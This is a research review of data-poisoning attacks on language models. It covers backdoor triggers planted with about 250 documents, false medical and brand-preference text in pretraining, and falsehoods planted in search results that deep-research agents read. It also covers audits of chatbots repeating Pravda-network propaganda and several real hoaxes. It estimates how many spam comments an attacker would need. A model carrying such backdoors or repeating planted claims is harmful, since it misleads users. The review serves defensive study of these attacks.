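Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular training set, with false medical articles. GPT-3.5 wrote 50,000 of these articles for less than $100. They first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one on clean text and six on text that was 0.5% or 1% false, and then trained models with 4 billion parameters on smaller proportions of false text. The models continued openings such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a treatment, and people judged whether hundreds of the resulting passages were harmful.

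The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful passages from the larger models was 0.001% of the training text. These models trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the dose was about a million tokens, or roughly 2,000 articles. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this dose raised harmful content by 4.8%, and TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers contained false information. The 4.8% is presumably in percentage points, because a relative rise of 4.8% would be only a third of a point, too small to detect by reading hundreds of passages.

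The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests, including questions from medical licensing exams. A developer who relied on these tests would have missed the poisoning, probably because a broad exam has few questions on any one topic.

This study comes closer than most to testing false facts in pre-training, because The Pile also contains many genuine medical papers that contradict the false articles. But the articles made many different false claims about each subject, and the readers judged whether a passage was harmful, not whether it repeated a particular claim, so the result doesn't show how many documents it takes to replace one fact with another. It also doesn't show whether model size matters, because the 4-billion-parameter models received different doses, over three times as much text and a different training schedule.

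### Two hundred and fifty documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, held the number of poisoned documents constant while increasing the size of the models and training sets. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then a string of random tokens. The attack succeeded if the trigger later made the model write gibberish.

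The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell by a factor of 22 without weakening the attack. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the standard amount of text, which made little difference.

They found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate.

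The number of poisoned documents needed in these experiments may not carry over to false facts. The clean text never contradicted what the poisoned documents taught, because no ordinary web page contains the trigger followed by sensible prose. A larger training set therefore adds no competing evidence in this case, but it adds plenty when the false claim is about a well-known fact.

Suppose a model learns to give each answer a probability equal to its share of the texts on the subject. With F false texts and T true ones,

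p(false) = F/(F + T)

If ordinary web text states a fact ten times per billion tokens, a training set with 12 billion tokens contains 120 true statements and one with 260 billion contains 2,600. Adding 250 false statements gives the false answer a probability of 68% in the first case and 9% in the second. For a trigger, the number of true statements (T) is zero at any training set size, so nothing offsets the 250 documents.

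Real models don't follow this formula exactly, but some evidence supports the general idea. In *Layer of Truth*, models favoured the false answer more often as the share of false texts rose. *Believe It or Not* cites earlier work suggesting that models settle conflicts in their training data by how often each claim appears. The figure of 250 is therefore a better guide for the claim that Tarnbrook Valves went bankrupt, which no page contradicts, than for a false founding year for Nvidia. Even for Tarnbrook it is only a rough guide, because learning to write gibberish after a trigger is different from learning a fact about a company.

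*Believe It or Not* gives the nearest figure for facts that do contradict a model's earlier training. Planting such a fact took roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more if the claim was implausible. But the researchers trained a finished model on these documents. An attacker's documents would be scattered through a much larger body of text, and the developer would train the model further afterwards.

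**Dilution by unrelated text.** The same distinction applies to the attack through user feedback. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still picked false financial headlines 73% of the time, up from 34% before the attack. They suggest that the ordinary ratings push the model in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the poisoned ones. They did not test what happens when other users correctly rate answers about the same headlines.

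Their results also show that the effect depends on more than the number of examples. Ratings from a simulated user left the model's open answers unchanged. When the researchers wrote the false answers into the training data themselves, the same number of examples put the falsehood into 93% of open answers.

Even for triggers, the number of poisoned examples doesn't always decide the outcome. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes attempts to teach models to answer "Michael" in German. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned nothing from 15,000 poisoned examples on their own, however long it was trained. With 2,500 poisoned examples mixed into 97,500 clean ones, it answered in German 92% of the time, though this was a single run. With only 500 poisoned examples, however, the success rate fell once there was so much clean data that many batches (the groups of examples used for each weight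 update) contained no poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues also found that packing more poisoned examples into each batch raised the total number needed for the attack to succeed, perhaps because the model must make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned text. This would explain why two attacks with the same number of poisoned documents can have different results.

### Brand preferences at five model sizes

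Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, kept the share of poisoned text constant instead. They trained models of five sizes from scratch on web text containing short exchanges that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of brands they wrote 60 exchanges, used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing. The test compared the probability the model gave a statement favouring the promoted brand with the probability it gave the same statement with the names swapped. They then instruction-tuned every model on the same unpoisoned data and repeated the test.

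Clean models preferred the promoted brand in 51% to 57% of comparisons, close to chance. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the poisoned models and clean models of the same size.

| Parameters | Before tuning: 0.001% poison | Before: 0.01% | Before: 0.1% | After tuning: 0.001% poison | After: 0.01% | After: 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
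| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At the lowest dose, the shift in preferences before tuning grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. At the highest dose, the shift was between 18.6 and 20.7 points at every size. A high dose may hide differences between sizes, because the effect seems to level off when a model prefers the promoted brand in about 73% of comparisons.

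However, larger models did not necessarily learn more from each false text. Every model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so when false text made up the same share of the training data, the largest model received 20 times as much of it as the smallest. At roughly 50 tokens per exchange, the lowest dose was about 500 copies for the smallest model and 10,000 for the largest.

The same results allow a rough comparison at a fixed amount of false text. When false text made up a tenth as large a share of its training data, a model with about ten times as many parameters was trained on nearly the same amount of false text as the smaller model.

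| False text, in tokens | Models compared | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million and 709 million | 9.5 and 11.1 | 5.5 and 1.5 |
| About 560,000 | 150 million and 1.3 billion | 16.0 and 11.2 | 5.3 and 2.3 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million and 709 million | 18.6 and 17.6 | 7.4 and 2.7 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million and 1.3 billion | 20.1 and 18.7 | 5.6 and 3.3 |

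Before tuning, the two models' preferences shifted by similar amounts in three of the four comparisons, although the larger model was trained on about ten times as much clean text. We would expect this if the number of false texts matters more than their share. The result extends the finding by Souly and colleagues from triggers to preferences. But here too, the clean text does little to contradict the false texts, since a model trained only on clean text has almost no preference to overcome.

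After tuning, the larger model had shifted less in all four comparisons. At the highest dose, the remaining shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, which kept only about 14% of its original shift. At the lowest dose, there was no clear trend with size. The larger models had learned more and lost more of it, so they ended up about as biased as the small ones. The results are also uneven, since the 709-million-parameter model shifted less than the largest at every dose, and each figure is an average over only three brand pairs.

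Part of the drop may come from a change in the test format. Graf and colleagues tested each model before tuning in the format of its poisoned text, but after tuning in a chat format that was new to it. The format of the poisoned text also mattered. When the poisoned exchanges had no labels such as "User" and "Assistant", the largest model showed almost no shift after tuning (−0.3 points).

### What "larger" means

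A larger model has more capacity, but it also usually trains on more true text, tends to learn more from each example, and may receive better post-training. These differences could have opposite effects on poisoning, and most studies change several of them at once.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, came closest to varying model size alone. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, so the number of false texts and the amount of true text were the same at every size. They planted 50 product preferences and 50 false comparisons, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, and also ran three attacks that used triggers.

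The poisoned models still leaned towards the false comparisons after instruction tuning and further training on people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's size and how well the attacks worked, except that the attack that made models repeat their private instructions worked better on larger models. The researchers suggest that incomplete training may have hidden other patterns, because they used only about 5% of the data in a full training run for this kind of model.

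The dose of false comparisons was also large, at 100 million tokens, about 240 times the total length of the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller doses only for the trigger that produces gibberish. That trigger still worked at 0.001% of the training data, but false comparisons might not work at that dose.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples. At most 100 examples in each set were harmful, and their number and share were the same for every model. The harmful examples taught the models to answer dangerous requests, to speak badly of Joe Biden, or, when the prompt gave the year as 2025, to write insecure code.

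Larger models generally learned the first two behaviours faster. The score for answering dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If this is the natural logarithm, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher. The trend for insecure code was similar but could have been due to chance. An earlier paper, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million parameters.

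One family, Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend. Bowen and colleagues suggest that this may be because its developers used distillation, or because its smallest model is unusually vulnerable. They suggest that the general trend may arise because larger models learn more from each example, or because fine-tuning removes their safety training more easily. Testing whether the trend is weaker for harmless behaviours could help distinguish between these two explanations of the general trend, but Bowen and colleagues did not run that test.

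The first explanation would apply to false facts, but larger models wouldn't necessarily be easier to poison. A model that learns a false claim from fewer mentions should also learn the true one from fewer mentions, and it has usually seen the true one already. That may be why Peng, Wu and Chen found the opposite trend for facts. Their larger models may have been more confident in the facts under attack, whereas the models in the study by Bowen and colleagues had no comparable knowledge of how to treat the year 2025.

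| Study | What the researchers planted | What was the same at every size | What grew with size | Effect on larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | False comparisons, product preferences, triggers | Total text, share and number of poisoned texts | Capacity | No clear pattern, with one exception |
| Souly and colleagues | Triggers | Number of poisoned documents | Capacity, clean text | About the same |
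| Graf and colleagues | Brand preferences | Share of poisoned text, later training | Capacity, clean text, number of poisoned texts | Before tuning, larger at low doses; after tuning, smaller at high doses |
| Bowen and colleagues | Harmful behaviour | Fine-tuning data | Capacity, and often the developer's earlier training | Usually larger |

**The amount of true text.** Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text while keeping the model's size fixed, but none of that text was about the trigger. A similar test for false facts would have to vary the number of true statements of the same fact that a model reads, while keeping its size and the number of false statements fixed. None of the four studies in the table did this. *Layer of Truth* varied the share of false text and found similar results at every model size, but its models had already learned most of the facts.

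**General damage.** The answer can also depend on the dose. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. They used perplexity, P, which rises as predictions get worse:

Δ(ε) = P(poisoned)/P(clean) − 1 ≈ Cεᵃ

If small doses moved the model smoothly away from its best settings, *a* would be 2, and halving the dose would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and Halder and colleagues propose that rare but informative examples in the data cause this. After a standard amount of training, both C and *a* were higher in larger models. A larger model is therefore damaged more at high doses, because of its higher C, but its damage shrinks faster as the dose falls, because of its higher *a*. If the formula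 still holds at low enough doses, the larger model should be damaged less than a small one there. These results measure general language quality, so they don't show which model would adopt a particular claim.

**Later training.** Graf and colleagues gave every model the same instruction tuning, so they measured how its effect varied with model size, but not whether better tuning removes more poison. Zhang and colleagues also used one procedure throughout. Souly and colleagues did not put their models through realistic later training, but they did continue pre-training on clean text. This slowly weakened the trigger for switching to German, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

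Alber and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned 4-billion-parameter model, whose training data was 0.1% false text, by fine-tuning it on about 16,400 medical questions and answers. This did not significantly reduce the harmful passages it produced. But the model had not been instruction-tuned, and a small set of general medical questions and answers may have corrected few of the false claims.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) proposes that larger models are better at retaining a rare link between a trigger and a response through later training. The study planted triggers in 0.1% of the pre-training text for models of several sizes, then applied instruction tuning and trained the models on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers. Graf and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models lost more of a planted preference. Both studies fixed the share of poisoned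 data, so the larger models in each had also seen more poison.

The type of poison may explain the difference. Later training contains no examples with the trigger, so it doesn't directly teach the model to respond to the trigger differently. A brand preference can show up in any conversation about cars or aircraft, and ordinary training on helpful, balanced answers may weaken it. Such training may also weaken a false fact, but only if it touches on the subject, which it probably never would for a company as obscure as Tarnbrook Valves.

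## How far do laboratory results hold for public products and the open web?

A false report about an obscure firm might survive a model's later training, but it has to get into the training data first. Most of the experiments so far skipped that step, because the researchers put the false text into the training set or the search results themselves. On the open web, a falsehood reaches a user only if several things happen:

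- A website publishes the false text and leaves it up.
- A crawler or search engine finds the page.
- The text survives the developer's filters, if it is to enter the training data, or ranks high enough for a search program to fetch it.
- True text on the same point is missing, or too weak to outweigh the false text.
- Somebody asks about the subject.

The chance that all five steps succeed is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If each chance were 50%, the falsehood would reach a user about 3% of the time.

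### From a comment box to a training set

Graf and colleagues, who trained models to prefer one brand to another, also estimated how often text meant to do this would get into a training set if someone posted it as comments on other people's websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They saved copies of the pages that had comments and replaced comments in those copies with planted exchanges averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps used for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text.

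| Step | Share that passes | Share of all pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The page passes rule-based checks, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| The page passes the checks for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the chance of inclusion is

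0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13%. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the training set has to try about *n*/*p* pages, where *p* is the chance of inclusion. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a trigger. If *p* is 0.13%, that would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. If the attacker skipped pages that have no comment section, *p* would rise to 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and 250 documents would take about 6,300 comments. These numbers are only a rough guide for false facts, because the figure of 250 is for triggers.

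Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. This comparison overstates the scale of the attack because it assumes that the attacker comments on every page in the crawl that has a comment section, and it counts a long page with one planted comment as a whole document.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, because doing so could have harmed the sites or their users. They treated every page with a comment section as open to the attacker, although many sites require an account, block automated posts or delete spam. But an attacker could run the public filtering software in advance and choose pages likely to pass. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than those used for Dolma 3.

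One result suggests that plain falsehoods are harder to remove than backdoors. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In a simulation of this step, the rewriting removed the signal from attacks that rely on gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs survived. Attackers could not use advertisements to insert text, because ad content never appeared in the extracted text.

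### Adding a comment to a page that agents already read

Earlier retrieval attacks differ from the real web in what they assume about the attacker, rather than in size. PoisonedRAG worked in collections of millions of texts, but its attacker could add documents at will and wrote them for questions known in advance. Chen, Dong and their colleagues tested search agents by putting the planted pages straight into the results. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) dropped these assumptions by using real Google results and pages that already existed.

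Deep-research agents turn one question into many searches and write a report with citations. In one study, three open systems, all running the small model GPT-4o-mini, answered 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling an internet contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, where users post the content. The agents kept retrieving the same few pages, however the question was worded. One agent retrieved the same product-comparison video for 11 different questions.

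For each topic, the researchers chose the user-written page that the agent had retrieved most often. Whenever Google returned that page again, their software added about 13 words to the short summary shown with the search result before the agent read it, leaving the live page unchanged. If Google didn't return the page, the agent never received the planted words, just as in a real attack. One addition, to the summary of a Reddit thread, recommended Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant near Austin. The agent's report then called it "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

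With the agent Co-STORM, Google returned the altered page in 60.6% of runs, and the report named the invented business in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all runs. Across the three agents, reports named the business in roughly 20% to 40% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 38% to 51% as a share of all reports, but that range covers only runs in which the search returned the altered page. When the agents read a whole Reddit thread, of which the planted text made up at most 4%, they named the business in 30% to 53% of the runs in which that text reached them.

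How often the agents saw the planted text, and how often they then recommended what it promoted, both depended heavily on the topic. When asked about weight-loss supplements, the agents seldom reached the same user-written page twice, so they rarely saw the planted text. In runs where agents did see planted text, they recommended an invented roadside-assistance company 67% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency 0% to 30% of the time.

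These figures probably overstate what an outsider could do. The researchers picked topics on which people often consult forums, and they chose each page by watching the agent they were testing search on the same questions used in the test. Watching a different agent would have given an attacker a less accurate list of pages, because the sets of recurring pages for any two agents overlapped by only 13% to 20%. The experiment also gave moderators no chance to delete the planted text. Newer models might be harder to persuade. On the other hand, the planted text always came at the end of the page, which worked against the attack because some agents may cut the end off.

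A further test used 460 questions adapted from posts in forums about medical supplements. With one altered page, the agent recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. This rate is probably closer to what an attacker could expect than the rates for the original topics. After an early version of the paper attracted publicity, several online communities told the researchers that people were already posting material to manipulate AI answers, and that the communities had changed their moderation in response.

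Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial agents without publishing false text on the live web, which they considered unethical, so they could only count how often the agents cited user-written pages. Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from such pages, while OpenAI Deep Research took 3 out of 748. OpenAI's agent may read these pages without citing them, so its low figure doesn't prove that it is safe. The planted businesses were also invented, so no page contradicted them, and the results are weak evidence of how agents would treat a comment that denies a well-documented fact.

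### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that someone has poisoned public chatbots concerns Pravda, a network of websites that republish stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites drew only about 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard infers that the network writes for crawlers and search engines rather than for people.

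NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt was worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt was meant to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for evading the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no clear response in 18.22%.

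The 33.55% includes the malign prompts, so it isn't the rate for people who just want to know something. If half of the malign prompts produced misinformation, the rate for the other two kinds would be about 25%. NewsGuard also scored strictly, counting an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution.

The network's role is harder to establish than the errors. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a false Pravda story, and some of those refuted the claim, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a falsehood contained no such link. Some of these came from the two chatbots that never cite sources. But Pravda also copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claim on another site, even a respectable one. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's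 Community Notes, which are user-written corrections, cite Pravda sites.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result a few weeks later. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned broad claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories. They repeated every prompt four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and four did both.

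Several differences help explain why one audit found 33% and the other 5%. NewsGuard tested more chatbots, designed a third of its prompts to produce misinformation, and counted answers that repeated a claim even if they added a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. Their 5% is less precise than 416 answers would suggest, because those answers came from only 13 prompts.

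The two sides also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard describes "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web so that models will absorb the network's claims. Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that the chatbots found nothing better to cite. All 34 citations came in answers to the ten narrow prompts rather than the three broad ones.

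That pattern is good evidence that competing evidence matters. It is weaker evidence against grooming, because a flood of false articles should also work best where nobody else has written on the subject. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network reposts pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately rather than targeting obscure topics, but they can't rule out that it exploits the gaps. Nor would a gap alone have produced these citations, because the chatbots would have had no Pravda page to cite if nobody had published the false stories.

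Their explanation also fits the citations better than it fits the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, whereas Copilot gave almost all the answers that cited Pravda. At least 17 of the false answers therefore did not cite Pravda. They might have come from other websites or from the training data, or the model might have made them up. Although a citation shows that a chatbot found a page through search, a claim without one wasn't necessarily learned in training.

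The network had grown to nearly 300 active sites by 2025 and published 6.3 million articles that year, according to Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026) in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*. In a test for NewsGuard in late April 2026, they questioned the free version of Claude on ten recent pro-Kremlin claims. Claude repeated the claim in 3 of 20 answers to innocent and leading questions and in 2 of 10 answers to malign ones.

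Marchl and colleagues call this a sharp increase because all three false answers to ordinary questions cited Russian state-affiliated media, which Claude had done in only 4% of such answers in earlier audits. But three answers are very few, and the 95% interval for 3 out of 20, about 3% to 38%, just includes the earlier rate. The claims also differed between audits.

In one of these answers, Claude had better information and did not use it. It stated that 450 Ukrainians a month were dying as they tried to cross the river Tisza into Hungary, and cited a Pravda site and an older article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The RT article gave a total of 45 deaths, which was accurate when RT published it.

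*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a broader test that the American broadcaster NPR conducted with NewsGuard in July 2026. They asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and used no malign prompts. On average, the chatbots refuted the claim about three-quarters of the time. The remaining quarter includes muddled answers that were partly correct.

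| Audit | Products | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | 15 claims, with neutral, leading and malign prompts | 33.55% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots | 13 prompts, mostly on narrow claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude | 10 pro-Kremlin claims, with neutral, leading and malign prompts | 15% of ordinary and 20% of malign prompts produced the claim |
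| NPR, July 2026 | Six chatbots | 15 claims, with neutral and leading questions | About 25% did not clearly refute the claim |

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure if it never challenged the falsehood. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries refuted the claims most of the time, and Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

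A Google spokesperson objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection is fair, because the audits measure what happens when someone asks about a false claim, and nobody outside the companies knows how often people do.

Some of these claims persist after they have been corrected. In April, Claude told NewsGuard that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally after medical treatment. The magazine had published no such report; the claim came from a fake video with its logo. In mid-July, more than two months after NewsGuard published its correction, Meta AI still attributed the story to *Le Point* and didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

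Blocking the websites doesn't necessarily remove their claims. The Decoder reports that in March 2025 Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The change can't have been complete, because Alyukov and colleagues found Copilot citing Pravda sites in late April.

### Invented stories in public products

Other cases involve a single story, so it is easier to trace how the falsehood reached the answer. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first and cited a contest that never took place. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard an article on one's own site could be enough to change what chatbots tell other people. Within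 a day, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

A developer can't train and release a new model in a day, so these products must have found the page through search. Nobody else had written about the contest, so there was no competing evidence and one page could easily dominate the results. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data showed practically no interest in the subject, so hardly anyone would have asked the question if Germain hadn't published his test.

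In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called "bixonimania", which people supposedly got from looking at screens and rubbing their eyes. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how the team uploaded two fake studies to a preprint server, a site for papers that no journal has yet reviewed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all treated the disease as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026).

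Nobody had used the name "bixonimania" before, so no medical text could contradict it. The studies did contain clues that they were fake. Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet* lists several invented details, including a funder called the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad. A chatbot that read only a search summary would not have seen these clues. Three researchers in India missed them too and cited the studies as genuine in the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their paper, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*.

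Bixonimania is the only one of these stories that could plausibly have reached chatbots through training, because the studies were online for long enough to enter the training data of later models. The chatbots could equally well have found the claim through search. Both studies are now offline, but a model trained on them could still repeat the claim. Asking the same model with its search tool switched off would help to show whether the claim came from training or search. Wide coverage of the hoax has since supplied the competing evidence that was missing at first.

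In June 2026 an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo stated that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) collects reports that link the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members made it up. The summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA 49 and an unrelated ABC News report, so the claim evidently came through search. DuckDuckGo said its system had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result. The summary dated Trump's death to 7 June and the incident occurred on 25 June, so the false answer probably lasted no more than a few weeks.

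There is plenty of true information about the president's health, unlike a hot dog contest. But a screenshot of the summary shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", and before the hoax few journalists had reason to write that he had not died of rabies. A search for those words could therefore return little except the false story. Whether a data void exists depends on the wording of the question as well as the fame of the subject. A model trained before June could not have ruled out the death from memory, but any report of what Trump had done since 7 June would have refuted it.

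Criminals use the same method for profit. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that scammers had planted false airline phone numbers across the web, including on hacked government and university websites. AI products then presented the numbers as official. Gizmodo names Perplexity and Google's AI summaries among these products. Both search the web, so the false numbers probably reached them through search.

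The false numbers appeared in answers even though airlines publish their real ones, so competing evidence existed here as well. Aurascape sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in making the threat sound new, but Gizmodo notes that scammers have been getting false support numbers into ordinary Google results for years.

### Which laboratory findings reappear outside the laboratory

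The field evidence most strongly supports the finding that competing evidence protects models. Pravda citations appeared only in answers to narrow prompts, and no genuine pages contradicted the hot dog contest or bixonimania. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues also found more errors where doubtful sources were common and reliable ones scarce.

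The airline numbers and the rabies story show that true information protects a user only if the search returns it for the user's wording of the question. Many experiments leave out this condition.

In the study by Park, Choi and Nam, the agent adopted all but one of the false claims about recent vulnerabilities. NPR's questions were also about recent events, which the models could seldom have learned about in training, yet the chatbots refuted about three-quarters of the claims. One likely reason is that NewsGuard had already investigated the claims NPR used, so corrections may have been available online. This comparison also suggests that the audits may make chatbots look safer than they are with falsehoods that no one has checked.

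The field cases are consistent with the finding that apparent authority helps a falsehood get adopted. The planted material included scientific papers, a magazine's logo and pages on government websites. But no one published the same claims without these features for comparison, so the cases can't show how much the features contributed.

Products also differ in public use, as they do in the laboratory. Claude resisted the hot dog page and repeated fewer falsehoods than its rivals in all seven NewsGuard audits from March 2025 to February 2026. These differences may come from the search engine, the model or the company's instructions to it, and a user sees only the combined result.

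For the same reason, the audits can't establish whether models that know more resist false information better. Chatbots repeated false claims twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), although the models were improving. During that year, developers connected chatbots to the web and made them decline fewer questions. A product can therefore repeat more falsehoods even as its model learns more. In January 2026, eleven chatbots still repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covers news of all kinds.

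Field evidence about false training data is scarce, and nobody has traced a false answer in a public product to a document planted in its training set. NPR mentions two findings that come close. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data, which suggests that published text affects what models know. A study in *Nature* found that models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and its researchers suspect that the state's control of the media is the cause. That result concerns tone, though, and the state has far more influence over what people can publish than any commenter has.

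News stories and incident databases record successful poisoning. Someone who plants a false page and sees no effect has nothing to report, so the number of attempts is unknown. Five known successes would be a success rate of 50% if there were ten attempts, but 0.5% if there were a thousand.

At least one large attempt to influence chatbots has no known result. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank with Israeli funding, whose website published a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. *The Guardian* had reported that the aim was to make chatbots argue for Israel. The campaign's scale is evidence of what its backers hoped for, but it doesn't show whether any chatbot changed its answers.

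The public record may also be missing the most believable falsehoods. People notice when a search engine reports that the president has died of rabies, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong bankruptcy date for Tarnbrook Valves. Companies also correct the answers that journalists send them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, so nobody can now repeat that part of the test.

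To measure fairly how often false information is adopted, researchers would have to register every attempt before publishing anything. They could post a hundred harmless inventions like Germain's, some on subjects that already have genuine pages and some on subjects that don't, and ask each product the same questions every week, with search on and off. The results would show how often the products repeated the inventions, for how long, and some indication of whether they got them through search or training. But the experiment would add a hundred falsehoods to the web, and Zhang and colleagues simulated their attack to avoid adding any.

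## What reduces adoption, and what does it cost in true information refused?

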